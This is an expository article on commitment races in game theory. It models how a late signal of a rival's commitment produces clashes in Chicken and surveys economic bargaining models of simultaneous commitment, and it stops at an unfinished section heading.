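# Commitment races when news of a rival's commitment arrives late

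## What a commitment race is

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. A party commits by giving up some of its own later options. For example, a buyer might sign a contract that fines him for paying above a certain price, a parliament might pass a law that forbids its trade negotiators to give way on tariffs, or a driver might throw his steering wheel out of the window. Committing can help a party because the other side then has to plan around the commitment. But it goes badly wrong when two parties commit at about the same time and each discovers too late what the other has done.

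The reasoning comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the basic argument has been in print since 1956. Daniel Kokotajlo gave the problem its current name in a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, which is mostly about AI agents that commit before they learn about each other. He dates earlier discussion of the problem to 2009.

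### The game of Chicken

The usual model is Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each can Dare (drive straight on) or Swerve (give way). *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls the drivers Alice and Bob and uses the following payoffs. A driver who Dares while the other Swerves gets 10. A driver who Swerves runs off the road and damages the car, and so gets −20 whatever the other driver does. If both Dare, they crash and die, and each gets −100. In the table, Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

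| | Bob Dares | Bob Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice Dares | −100, −100 | 10, −20 |
| Alice Swerves | −20, 10 | −20, −20 |

Alice's best choice depends on Bob's. If he Swerves, she does better to Dare (10 against −20). If he Dares, she does better to Swerve (−20 against −100). The same is true for Bob. If we ignore strategies that involve choosing at random, the game therefore has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither driver could gain by changing only their own choice. In one, Alice Dares and Bob Swerves, and in the other, Bob Dares and Alice Swerves. Each driver gets 30 points more in the equilibrium where they Dare, so they prefer different ones, and the rules don't determine which one occurs.

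In this version of Chicken, both cars end up in the shrubbery if both drivers Swerve, which is a worse result than in most versions. The two drivers' payoffs add up to −10 if exactly one Dares, −40 if both Swerve, and −200 if both Dare. When only one driver insists on going straight, the outcome is unfair to the other, but the pair loses less in total than in any other case. The pair loses the most when both drivers insist.

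Now suppose that Alice pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Bob is looking. She can no longer Swerve, so Bob gets −20 if he Swerves and −100 if he doesn't. He Swerves, and Alice gets 10. She gains solely by removing one of her own options, because Bob was counting on her to take it.

But Bob has to see Alice's discarded wheel while he can still turn. If he is checking his mirror when she throws it out, it has no effect on what he does next. He may go on expecting her to give way. He may even throw out his own wheel before he looks up, in which case they each get −100.

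### Why fewer options can be a strength

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that money, skill and toughness often matter less to bargaining power than people tend to think. He thought they are sometimes even a disadvantage, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

His main example is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this, but she would accept much less if she had to. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so either could always be pressed to give a little more, and there is no obvious place to stop. The buyer announces that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller has reason to doubt him, because he would still come out ahead at $17,000 or $19,000.

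So he makes it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000 he would now spend $22,000 on something worth $20,000 to him, so he really would rather walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house, and the penalty the buyer arranged for himself has brought him the best price he asked for.

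Schelling connects this with the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about road accidents. One party may lose the ability to prevent a collision before the other does. A commitment deliberately leaves the last clear chance to the other side. A driver does this by speeding up until he cannot stop, provided the other driver realises it.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes the power to commit as equivalent to having the first move. He adds that the contest is still unlike a foot race, where the fastest runner wins. The party that commits cannot control the other party. It can only change what the other expects and leave it to draw the conclusion. To work, a commitment has to bind its maker, and the other side has to believe it and know of it before binding itself. A commitment can therefore fail even when its maker has carried it out perfectly.

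Schelling points out that a finite penalty makes a commitment binding only if it is large enough to change what its maker would actually do. A bet of $3,000 would not have held the house buyer to $16,000, because he would still have gained from paying anything up to $17,000 and losing the bet. A seller who knew that would have asked for nearly $17,000. In Chicken, suppose that Alice keeps her wheel but arranges to pay a fine if she Swerves. When Bob Dares, she loses 20 plus the fine if she Swerves and 100 if she crashes, so the fine has to exceed 80 to commit her. With a fine of 50 she would still Swerve, but she would lose 70 instead of 20.

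Even a large enough penalty can fail, because the seller might offer the person who took the bet a small sum to cancel it. That person gets nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so even a small sum would leave them better off. Schelling concluded that such contracts are weaker than they look whenever the third party is easy to reach, and that they often just shift the bargaining to that party.

A commitment also has to be credible, meaning that the other party has good reason to believe its maker will keep it. Words alone seldom give that reason. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he is given $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. In the later book, he treats the problem as one of evidence. A man can show somebody that his gun is loaded, but he cannot prove it by saying so over the telephone.

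*Credible Commitments*, a university lecture, sorts ways of gaining credibility into three kinds: reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk. Throwing out the wheel reduces freedom of action, and the bet on the house changes future payoffs. A party manipulates risk when it makes a disaster more likely but not certain, for instance by leaving part of the decision to chance.

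The lecture also argues that a threat can be convincing even if it would hurt the person who makes it more than the target. Thinking otherwise is a common mistake, and Schelling had rejected the same idea. In Chicken, if the crash is ten times worse for Alice, at −1,000, but still −100 for Bob, his decision doesn't change. Once her wheel is gone, he gets −20 if he Swerves and −100 if he doesn't, so he still Swerves. Her greater loss doesn't affect the outcome because she has no choice left to make.

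Schelling gives an example in a footnote that shows why the timing of the news matters. Striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and stopped 48 passenger trains and 144 freight trains. A sit-down works because the engineer can still brake. Schelling suggests that the engineer set the throttle to a slow forward speed, climb down in full view of everybody, walk through the station and get back on when the train catches up. Only the strikers can then prevent an accident, so they will have to move. They can defeat this tactic by locking themselves to the rails and throwing away the key, but they must convince the engineer of this before he leaves the cab.

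The outcome depends on whether one side learns of the other's commitment before making its own. If the engineer is still at the throttle when he learns that the strikers have locked themselves to the tracks, he stops the train. If the strikers see him jump while they can still stand up, they get off the tracks. But if he jumps just as they are snapping the locks shut, each side has made a move that would have won had it been the only one, and the train keeps going. This is a clash, in which both parties have bound themselves to commitments that they cannot both meet without heavy loss.

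Threats depend on the timing of news in the same way, since a threat is a commitment to respond in a certain way to something the other side might do. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and plans to announce it a few days later. The American attack starts before the announcement, so the machine doesn't deter it.

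### From commitment to race

When both sides can use the tactic, speed starts to matter. Schelling imagines a culture in which everybody accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer first says "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only take it or leave it. If the seller first says "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer has the same choice. Whoever speaks first gets the $3,000 difference. Patience and skill at haggling don't matter, because the first offer ends the haggling.

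There is no race if only one side can commit. Schelling considers a case where the buyer belongs to the group that honours the oath, the seller does not, and both know it. The buyer can then make a binding final offer, but the seller cannot. Schelling also finds it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the methods they try are ambiguous or only occasionally available. This is a fair reason to doubt that pure commitment races are common among humans, though a weaker one where contracts, machines or software make it quick and easy to bind oneself.

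Kokotajlo describes the race as one in which the parties want to commit as soon as possible. He finds it somewhat silly that two supposedly rational agents would hurry to limit their own options before the other can limit theirs. He also uses the example of drivers throwing out their steering wheels. The first to do so wins, but if both do so at the same time, the result is a disaster. By "the same time" he means that each acts without knowing what the other has done, even if they act at different moments.

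In the oath-keeping culture, the two people are in the same room, so whoever speaks second has already heard the first offer. The slower party hears the oath and gives in, losing money but avoiding a deadlock. With instant news, then, a commitment race produces a winner and a loser but no deadlock. Schelling saw that this changes when the two have to deal by letter, since each can commit before the other's letter arrives.

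The news delay is the time between when one party commits and when the other has proof of it. With a delay, the order in which the parties commit can differ from the order in which they find out. The first mover is whoever commits earlier, and the second mover is whoever commits later, even if neither knows which is which. Schelling's rule that the first to commit wins depends on the news arriving in time, because a first mover wins nothing until the news reaches the other side.

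This doesn't explain why the second mover would commit at all. If Alice has already thrown out her steering wheel, Bob gains nothing by throwing out his own, because she can no longer respond. He would only lower his payoff from −20 to −100. A reader of *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* raised roughly this objection in the comments, pointing out that the second mover already had the option not to commit. Bob could keep his wheel, watch Alice's car, and Swerve if he has to.

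## Two drivers and a late signal: why the second mover commits

The reply in the comments was that Bob doesn't know he is second. Alice has already thrown out her wheel, but proof of this hasn't reached him, and he commits because, as far as he knows, he could still be first. The commenter who had raised the objection called this "a very critical deviation from the standard problem statement" and wanted the post to make it clear. The post's author then edited the example so that Bob throws out his wheel because he didn't notice in time that Alice had thrown out hers.

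If news is instant, the objection is correct. The reply explains why late news could change this, but it doesn't settle whether Bob should take the risk. He would lose much more in a crash than he would gain by winning, so his choice depends on how likely he is to be first or second. The same commenter thought that the speed of information would be fairly easy to model separately from the side payments that the post also allows, and in a simple case it is.

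### A model of the delay

The model below is an illustration, not a published result. Alice and Bob play Chicken with the same payoffs as before, on a road so long that they never run out of time. A driver commits by throwing out the wheel, but can do so only at an opening. Each driver's openings come at random, at an average rate of λ per second, and don't depend on the other driver's openings or on the time since the last one. When a driver commits, proof reaches the other exactly d seconds later. Each driver commits at the first opening unless proof has already arrived that the other has committed, in which case the driver keeps the wheel and Swerves.

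With openings of this kind, the probability that a driver gets none in d seconds is e^(−λd), where e is about 2.718. The product λd is the average number of openings a driver gets while news is on its way. If each driver gets an opening every ten seconds on average and news takes one second to arrive, λd is 0.1, and the probability of no opening during that second is e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%.

Suppose that Bob gets an opening more than d seconds into the drive and has heard nothing. He knows that Alice had not committed by d seconds ago, since he would have heard by now if she had. But he doesn't know whether she has committed since then. She commits at her first opening, so the probability that she still hasn't is the probability that she had no opening in the last d seconds, e^(−λd). In the example, Bob can be 90.5% confident that he is first.

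Being first doesn't make him safe. His own news takes d seconds to reach Alice, and she will commit if she gets an opening before it arrives. The probability that she doesn't is again e^(−λd). Bob therefore avoids a clash only if Alice has no opening in the d seconds before he commits and none in the d seconds after. The probability of a clash is

p = 1 − e^(−2λd).

If Bob commits in the example, the probability that Alice also commits is 18.1%. This is the sum of a 9.5% probability that she has already committed, making Bob the second mover, and an 8.6% probability that he is first but she commits before hearing about it. Two commitments less than d seconds apart therefore happen "at the same time" in the sense of *The Commitment Races problem*.

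### When committing is worth the risk

If Bob commits, he gets 10 when there is no clash and −100 when there is, so on average he gets 10 − 110p. If he never commits, Alice eventually will. He will then hear about it and Swerve, for −20. Committing is at least as good as never committing if

10 − 110p ≥ −20,

which means that p can be at most 30/110, or 3/11 (about 27.3%). Putting in the formula for p gives λd ≤ ½ ln(11/8), or about 0.159. In other words, a driver's openings have to be at least 6.3 times as far apart, on average, as the time the news takes. If news takes one second and openings come every ten seconds, this condition holds. Committing is then worth −9.9 to Bob on average, which is poor but still better than −20.

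Under these assumptions, the reply holds when the delay is short. Bob commits even though he knows that nearly one in five such commitments ends in a crash. If Alice committed half a second before him, she had also heard nothing and had the same reason to commit.

Openings in the first d seconds of the drive need a separate check because no news could have reached Bob yet, so he can't infer anything from silence. But Alice has also had less time to commit. If Bob's opening comes t seconds into the drive, where t < d, the probability of a clash is 1 − e^(−λ(t+d)), which is smaller than p. In the example, it is 9.5% at the very start instead of 18.1%. Because the risk is lower, a driver who is willing to commit later is even more willing to commit during these first d seconds.

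Bob could also let an opening pass, listen for news, and commit at the next opening if he hears none, but this is never better than committing now. If he hears that Alice has already committed, he avoids a crash but gets −20. If he hears nothing, he learns only that Alice had not committed by d seconds before the next opening. He still knows nothing about the latest d seconds, so the risk is 18.1% again and committing is worth −9.9 again. Skipping several openings doesn't help either. If he skips one in the first d seconds, the next is worth less than the one he skipped.

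This makes the rule an equilibrium whenever λd is at most about 0.159, meaning that if one driver follows it, the other can't do better with a different plan. The table shows what happens at different delays. The second and third columns apply to a driver who has heard nothing and gets an opening after the first d seconds, and the last two apply to the whole race.

| λd | Probability that committing ends in a clash | Average payoff from committing | Share of races that end in a clash | Average payoff per driver in the race |
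|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0% | −5 |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 7.8 | 1.0% | −5.9 |
| 0.05 | 9.5% | −0.5 | 4.9% | −9.6 |
| 0.10 | 18.1% | −9.9 | 9.5% | −14.0 |
| 0.159 | 27.2% | −20.0 | 14.7% | −19.0 |

A race ends in a clash if the second driver gets an opening within d seconds of the first driver's commitment. This happens in a fraction 1 − e^(−λd) of races. A single commitment is nearly twice as likely as a race to end in a clash, because every clash involves two commitments and every other race involves only one.

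At λd = 0.2, committing would be worth −26.3. A driver who expected the other to commit at the first opening would then rather keep the wheel, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium. Long delays are not necessarily safe, though, because if Alice expected Bob always to hold back, she would commit at once. The drivers would need a more complicated strategy, and the calculation above doesn't determine what it would be or how often they would crash.

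### Is the race worse than having no commitments?

With instant news, one driver gets 10 and the other gets −20. Each is equally likely to win, so each averages −5. A delay of λd = 0.1 lowers that average to −14.0, entirely because of clashes.

We can also compare the race with ordinary Chicken, in which neither driver can commit and each chooses without knowing what the other will do. Besides the two equilibria in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves, there is a third if the drivers can choose at random, in which each Dares with probability 3/11. This is the same number as before because the trade-off is the same. When the other driver Dares with probability 3/11, a driver gets −20 on average from either Dare or Swerve. In this equilibrium, the drivers crash in 7.4% of games and both Swerve in 52.9%.

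The drivers average a better payoff in the race than in ordinary Chicken at every delay for which the rule is an equilibrium, even though the race produces more crashes once λd is above about 0.077. At λd = 0.159, they crash in 14.7% of races, about twice as often as in ordinary Chicken, but still average −19.0. The race does better because at least one driver always goes straight, whereas without commitments both end up in the shrubbery more than half the time.

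But whether the power to commit helps the pair depends a lot on how bad it is for both drivers to Swerve, and in this version of Chicken it is unusually bad. Suppose they get 0 each instead of −20 when both Swerve, while the other payoffs stay the same. In the random equilibrium, each driver now Dares with probability 1/9, and they crash in only 1.2% of games and average −2.2. The payoffs in the race don't change, because one driver always commits and so they never both Swerve. Even with instant news, the race averages −5, which is worse than having no way to commit. Each driver would still commit at the first opening if λd were below 0.159, because a driver who holds back while the other commits gets −20.

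### Faster drivers

The drivers' payoffs depend only on the product λd, so doubling how often both get openings has the same effect as doubling how long the news takes. But a driver gains by becoming faster if the other does not. Suppose λd starts at 0.05 for both drivers, and each can double their own by practising how to take the wheel off. The table gives the average payoffs in the race, with Alice's first.

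| | Bob stays at 0.05 | Bob doubles to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays at 0.05 | −9.6, −9.6 | −16.1, −6.1 |
| Alice doubles to 0.10 | −6.1, −16.1 | −14.0, −14.0 |

Alice does better if she practises, whether or not Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. If they both practise, each gets −14.0 instead of −9.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party has a good reason to do something that leaves both worse off when both do it. The drivers are now racing to prepare as well as to commit, and the news still takes just as long to arrive.

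The slower driver also faces more risk when committing. If Alice has doubled her rate and Bob hasn't, an opening is worth −0.5 to her and −9.9 to him, because his risk depends on how often she gets openings. If the difference in speed is large enough, the slower driver would do better not to commit.

### Worse crashes, unequal delays and deadlines

If a crash costs both drivers 1,000 instead of 100, committing is worthwhile only if the probability of a clash is at most 30/1,010, or about 3%. The limit on λd falls from 0.159 to about 0.015, so openings have to be about 66 delays apart. In a comment in the same discussion, which refers to the more common version of Chicken, Alice commits only if she thinks the odds that she is first are more than 1,000 to 1. Requiring such high odds makes sense when a crash is very bad compared with what a driver can win.

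Now suppose that the crash is ten times worse for Alice alone. With instant news, this made no difference once her wheel was gone. With a delay, the larger loss puts her at a disadvantage because it affects whether she should commit at all. At λd = 0.05, if Bob commits at his first opening, committing is worth −86.1 to Alice, so she does better to keep her wheel and accept −20. Bob still loses only 100 in a crash, so he can commit, and he will win.

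The two delays can also differ. Bob may see Alice's car clearly while she has trouble seeing his. A driver who commits still faces risk in two periods. In the period just before, the other driver may already have committed without this driver having seen it yet. In the period just after, the other driver may commit before seeing this driver's commitment. Once the drive has lasted longer than both delays, the risk therefore depends on the sum of the delays and is the same for both drivers.

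They don't win equally often, though. If λ times the delay is 0.02 for news of Alice's commitment and 0.18 for news of Bob's, Alice wins 49.0% of races, Bob wins 41.8%, and 9.2% end in a clash. Alice does better because Bob usually learns in time that she has committed. This is a reason to commit where the other side can see it, as Schelling's train engineer does.

If the cars will meet at a fixed time, a commitment made in the last d seconds can't influence the other driver, because proof of it would arrive too late. Throwing out the wheel then is no better than driving straight on. It may be worse, since news of an earlier commitment by the other driver could still arrive, and a driver without a wheel couldn't respond. If nobody has committed before the last d seconds, the drivers are effectively playing ordinary Chicken from then on. If the whole drive takes less than d seconds, they are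 playing it from the start. In the Boomerang example, the drivers have three minutes and commit one and two seconds after the start, so the deadline doesn't matter unless the news is extremely slow.

The model also assumes that every attempt to commit works and that the news is always true. But negotiators can't count on their attempts to commit working, and firms often can't be sure that news of a rival's commitment is true.

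### Published models of moving first

Economists have long studied games in which players choose when to act. In a war of attrition, the player who waits longest wins the prize, while in a pre-emption game it is better to go first. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) credits Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) with the standard model of pre-emption, in which each player moves earlier to keep the other from taking the leader's advantage. These games resemble a commitment race, but economists often model them with one of two extreme assumptions about news.

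With the two drivers, d is zero if news is instant and infinite if no news arrives. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) concentrates on the first case, in which all players know, at any time, everything the others did before that time. For the second case, according to *A Reverse War of Attrition*, Park and Smith (2008) cover both wars of attrition and pre-emption games with a model in which players don't observe each other's actions and a player's reward depends on the order in which the players stop.

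Even with instant news, two players may choose the same moment to move. If time is continuous, there is no next moment at which the slower one could react, so the modeller has to decide what happens in a tie. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) considers two firms that each want to invest before the other. If both plan to invest as soon as each would rather lead than follow, the paper assumes, for simplicity, that each gets the follower's payoff. In Chicken, the same convention would give each driver −20 instead of the crash payoff, so committing at the same moment would no longer cause a crash in the model. In *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), the players' strategies have an extra part that lets them control the probability of moving simultaneously.

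Either approach makes sense when Alice and Bob commit at the same instant. But when news arrives late, they can clash even if they commit at clearly different times. A rule for ties doesn't help once both steering wheels are gone, and neither driver could have controlled the probability of a clash by watching the other more closely.

*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* mentions models in which a player can react only after a positive delay, and describes such a model as "not very conclusive regarding preemption". The delay is a defect for the paper's purpose, which is to describe mathematically players who respond to each other without any lag, but it is the feature of interest in a commitment race with late news.

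*Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) studies repeated games in which each player gets a private signal about what has happened, some number of periods late. The delay can vary up to a fixed limit. The paper compares each such game with a version that has the same payoffs but instant signals. This is close to the comparison above between a race with late news and a race with instant news, though the paper deals with repeated play in general and not with races to commit.

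*Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that includes a delay in noticing that the opponent has committed. A humanoid robot shoots at a goal, and a four-legged robot tries to save the shot. The shooter commits physically, not by announcement, when its body has moved too far for it to change sides. In simulation, this happened about 0.29 seconds before it touched the ball.

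Their first proposition gives the condition under which the shooter can still respond to a keeper that has committed. It counts time backwards from the end of the play. Let τᵈ be the latest point at which the keeper can choose, τᶜ the point at which the shooter loses one of its options, and ℓ the time the shooter needs to notice the keeper's move and act on it. The shooter can respond with both sides of the goal still open if and only if τᵈ − ℓ > τᶜ. In an invented example, the keeper has to choose with 0.40 seconds left and the shooter loses an option with 0.29 seconds left. A shooter that needs 0.05 seconds can respond with 0.35 seconds left, while both options are open. One that needs 0.15 seconds would respond with 0.25 seconds left, after it has lost an option.

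This is a precise version of the question of whether news arrives in time, but it doesn't show how often two parties would clash. A penalty kick is a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, so it has no outcome like a crash, which both sides would want to avoid.

The experiments show how much the value of information can depend on when it arrives. In simulation, the basic keeper judged the side of the shot correctly 36.7% of the time and saved 24.0% of shots. A keeper that waited longer was right 73.2% of the time but saved only 24.6%. A third keeper, with a better prediction system, was right about as often, 72.2% of the time, and saved 47.2%. Against a shooter programmed to feint, however, the keeper that waited saved 73.6% of shots, compared with 50.2% for one that acted on its early prediction. The two drivers don't have to worry about feints, since a missing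 steering wheel can't be one.

Another reason to wait is to find out what kind of opponent one is facing. In *brook no compromise*, a model of political bargaining, players can commit to hardball, and some are soft types who differ in how much they lose by compromising. If a player races to commit whatever its type, its opponent can't infer from this whether it would have compromised. In the model, when a soft type on one side is less inclined to delay hardball, a soft type on the other side delays even longer. Alice and Bob know each other's payoffs, so when Bob hears nothing, he learns only that Alice hadn't committed d seconds ago. Negotiators usually know less about each other, so silence can also be evidence of what the other side is willing to accept.

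## Negotiators who bind themselves at the same time

Negotiators often can't be sure that their commitments will hold, whereas Alice and Bob know that throwing out a steering wheel works. A union leader might promise her members that she will never accept a raise below 5%, then discover a month later that they would forgive her for accepting 3%. Most economic models of simultaneous commitment are about this uncertainty rather than slow news, but both give each side a similar reason to risk committing.

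### Finding out too late what it costs to back down

Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to turn Schelling's argument into a formal model. Two negotiators announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each decides whether to stand firm or accept what the other has offered. Backing down may carry a penalty, and each negotiator learns their own penalty only after making a demand. Neither learns the other's penalty, so both may stand firm and get nothing.

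Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) uses a simpler version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum. Each negotiator independently faces the high cost, and is therefore bound, with probability q. If both back down, each takes what the other offered and they split the rest equally.

Suppose Carol and Dan are dividing $100, q is 0.4, and both plan to demand $50. Carol considers demanding $75 instead. The table shows what would happen if each of them backs down whenever they are free to do so.

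| Who is bound | Probability | Carol gets | Dan gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | $62.50 | $37.50 |
| Only Carol | 24% | $75 | $25 |
| Only Dan | 24% | $50 | $50 |
| Both | 16% | $0 | $0 |

Carol averages $52.50, more than the $50 she would get by keeping to the even split. Each also does better on average by backing down when it is free. Carol would then expect $57.50 from backing down and $45 from standing firm, and Dan would expect $32.50 and $30.

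Dan has the same reason to raise his demand. In one equilibrium, both demand $70, they clash 16% of the time, and each averages $42. Both would prefer the even split, but each would gain by departing from it. Dutta proves that every equilibrium carries some risk of a clash when q is below ½. For any q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which the two clash with probability q².

### Attempts that succeed with probability q

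In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) remove the choice of whether to back down. A negotiator can pay a small cost c to attempt a commitment, and the attempt succeeds with probability q whatever the demand. Their main results concern the outcomes that remain after repeatedly ruling out any strategy that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does.

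In a simple example, Carol and Dan have $100 to divide. If neither is bound, they split it equally. If only one is bound, the other accepts what is left. If both are bound to incompatible demands, they get nothing, because they have no agreed fallback.

Carol has no reason to pay c for a commitment to $50 or less. If Dan isn't bound, she can get $50 without one. If he is bound to $60, she can get the remaining $40 by waiting, and no commitment of her own could get her more.

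Dan can reason in the same way, so Carol can expect any commitment he makes to be for more than $50. If both are bound, they will therefore clash however much she demanded. The size of her demand matters only if she is bound and he isn't, in which case she gets everything she demanded. So if she attempts a commitment at all, she should demand the whole $100. This leaves each of them to choose between demanding everything and waiting.

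If commitments always succeed (q = 1), Carol's best choice depends on Dan's. If he demands everything, she gets nothing by waiting and loses c by committing too, so she waits. If he waits, she demands everything. There are three possible outcomes: Carol takes everything, Dan takes everything, or each chooses at random, waiting with probability c/50. If c is $1, each demands everything 98% of the time, and they clash 96% of the time.

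Now suppose q is 0.8. If Dan tries to take everything, he fails 20% of the time. If Carol waits, she gets $50 when he fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10. If she also tries to take everything, there is a 16% chance that only she succeeds, which gives her $100, and a 4% chance that both fail, which gives her $50. She averages $18 before the cost of the attempt, so she should make it if it costs less than $8. She has even more to gain from an attempt if Dan waits. When the cost is below $8, both therefore try to take everything, and they clash 64% of the time.

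In general, both make the attempt as long as c is less than 50q(1 − q) dollars.

| q | Probability of a clash | Average payoff to each, before the cost | Cost below which both attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4% | $48.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.50 | 25% | $37.50 | $12.50 |
| 0.80 | 64% | $18.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.95 | 90% | $4.88 | $2.38 |
| 0.99 | 98% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

More reliable commitments make the pair worse off, because neither attempt discourages the other and both are more likely to succeed. The two outcomes without a clash return only when success is certain, because even a small chance that Dan will fail is enough to make Carol try if trying takes little effort.

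The result also depends on how much worse a clash is than giving in. In this example, Carol gets nothing if she gives in to a demand for everything, so a clash costs her only c more than giving in. The two drivers lose much more by crashing than by giving way. If a clash cost Carol and Dan another $20 each, perhaps through a strike, Carol would average only $5.20 by trying to match Dan's demand at q = 0.8 and would do better to wait for $10.

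### Not knowing who is bound and not knowing who is first

Carol tries to bind herself for much the same reason that Bob throws out his steering wheel. Bob hopes Alice hasn't committed yet, while Carol hopes Dan's attempt will fail.

We can combine the two problems by letting Dan go first. Suppose that q is still 0.8 and that Carol sees whether his attempt has succeeded before she decides. If it has, she gains nothing by trying too, so she waits. If it has failed, she tries to take everything. They never clash, and before costs Dan averages $82 and Carol $18.

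If Carol has to act before she hears whether Dan has committed, both try to take everything and each averages $18. Carol's average before costs is the same as when she hears in time, but Dan's is $64 lower. In this example, Dan, who moves first, bears the whole loss from clashes and has much more reason than Carol to want the news to arrive promptly. If the news is late half the time, they clash in 32% of cases, because Carol still tries to take everything when she has heard nothing.

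Faster news reduces clashes between the drivers because the slower one can still hold back. It doesn't help Carol and Dan if they must act at the same moment. They also have no reason to hurry, since acting a second earlier doesn't make an attempt more likely to succeed. Uncertain success can therefore produce clashes without a race to be first.

### When a negotiator can still back down

In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) point out that the 2008 result assumes negotiators can attempt commitments only before the talks and can't be certain of succeeding. Dutta questions a different assumption, that the chance of success doesn't depend on how much a negotiator demands.

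If Carol demands $90 instead of $60, Dan has more to lose by giving in, so he is more likely to stand firm. Dutta's 2011 model includes this effect by letting the cost of backing down take any value from zero to more than the whole sum. After making their demands, both sides see both costs, with a very small error, and then decide whether to back down.

If both sides face the same cost of backing down, there are no clashes in equilibrium. When one demand is sufficiently higher than the other and the cost is low enough for someone to back down, the side with the higher demand gives way. Each negotiator therefore prefers to make the lower of two incompatible demands, so no such pair can be an equilibrium. If the two costs are independent, there is also no clash in equilibrium as long as high costs are common enough. This means that, for any amount up to the whole sum, each cost must be at least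 as likely to exceed that amount as a cost drawn uniformly between zero and the whole sum.

But clashes return if the penalty for backing down can only be zero or prohibitive, even if it is the same for both sides. This is because a negotiator's ability to back down then need not depend on the demands. The prediction of frequent clashes therefore fits best where a commitment either holds completely or fails completely, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws away the steering wheel.

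*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023, *Review of Economic Studies*) lets negotiators try again after their demands clash. A negotiator can always back down, but the penalty grows with the size of the concession. In equilibrium nobody backs down, because a negotiator who expected to do so would have done better to ask for the smaller amount in the first place. In each round, either the demands are exactly compatible or both sides stand firm and meet again.

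The negotiators agree within a limited time. If they avoid any plan that both would later want to renegotiate, they agree at once. As the penalty for conceding becomes extremely large, only one division remains possible, and it gives each side a fixed share of the gains. The shares depend on how patient each side is and how large its penalty is.

This is much more hopeful, but Dutta considers only equilibria in which the negotiators don't choose their demands at random, so each can predict exactly what the other will demand. Bob lacks this advantage because he can't predict when Alice will get an opening.

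A clash can also end because a commitment wears off. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last for a random time. The negotiators start with incompatible commitments and agree once one commitment lapses. They lose time but not the whole sum, and the terms are more equal if commitments lapse quickly.

### Leaders who commit in public

A political leader can commit by making a demand in public. If the leader backs down, voters may punish the retreat at the next election. Dutta, following Fearon (1994), calls this an audience cost. Its size depends on how much voters care about the dispute, which may not be clear when the leader speaks.

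Dutta's example is a dispute in India between the campaigner Anna Hazare and the government over an anti-corruption bill. Hazare's demand was unconstitutional, but the government had a poor record on corruption, so neither side could be sure whom the public would support. Hazare then attracted unprecedented support and would have lost credibility with a great many people if he had retreated. Opinion polls, news reports and rallies made it clear to everybody that the government had less to lose, and it backed down.

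The government heard Hazare's demand as soon as he made it, but took longer to find out how firmly he was bound. News of a commitment can therefore arrive late even when everybody watches the speech live. By the time polls show how firmly one leader is bound, the other may have made a promise too. In Dutta's account, however, both sides learn how much each would lose by backing down before they decide whether to concede, so the side with less to lose can still back down.

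### Several parties and a unanimous vote

International bodies often need the consent of every member. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) study a model with three or more parties. At the start of each round, every party can try to commit to rejecting any offer below a certain share. Each attempt may fail, independently of the others. One party is then chosen at random to make a proposal, and the rest vote on it. If the proposal doesn't get enough votes, another round begins.

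A party's attempt to commit fails when it finds a loophole, a term Miettinen and Vanberg borrow from Schelling. For example, a country might insist publicly that each state's climate measures be proportional to its emissions per person. If new evidence shows that the country's own emissions are much higher than expected, its negotiators have an excuse to reconsider.

Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with wasteful delay. Equilibria without delay exist only if commitments are reliable enough and there are few enough parties. The delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. But if the rules allow agreement with even one party dissenting, every equilibrium is efficient. These results apply to strategies that don't depend on earlier rounds.

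When several negotiators bind themselves at the same time, the voting rule determines what happens to one that asks for too much. Suppose that four countries are dividing $100 million and one refuses to accept less than $40 million. If all four must agree, the others have to give it that much or wait for its commitment to fail. If three votes are enough, they can leave it out, so each country has a reason to ask for less than the others. When there are only two negotiators, neither can leave the other out, because an agreement needs both.

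Miettinen and Vanberg think Turkey's announcement before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO may be a case of aggressive commitment. They cite observers who saw it as an attempt to get concessions from the United States and other members.

### Claims that the other side can't see clearly

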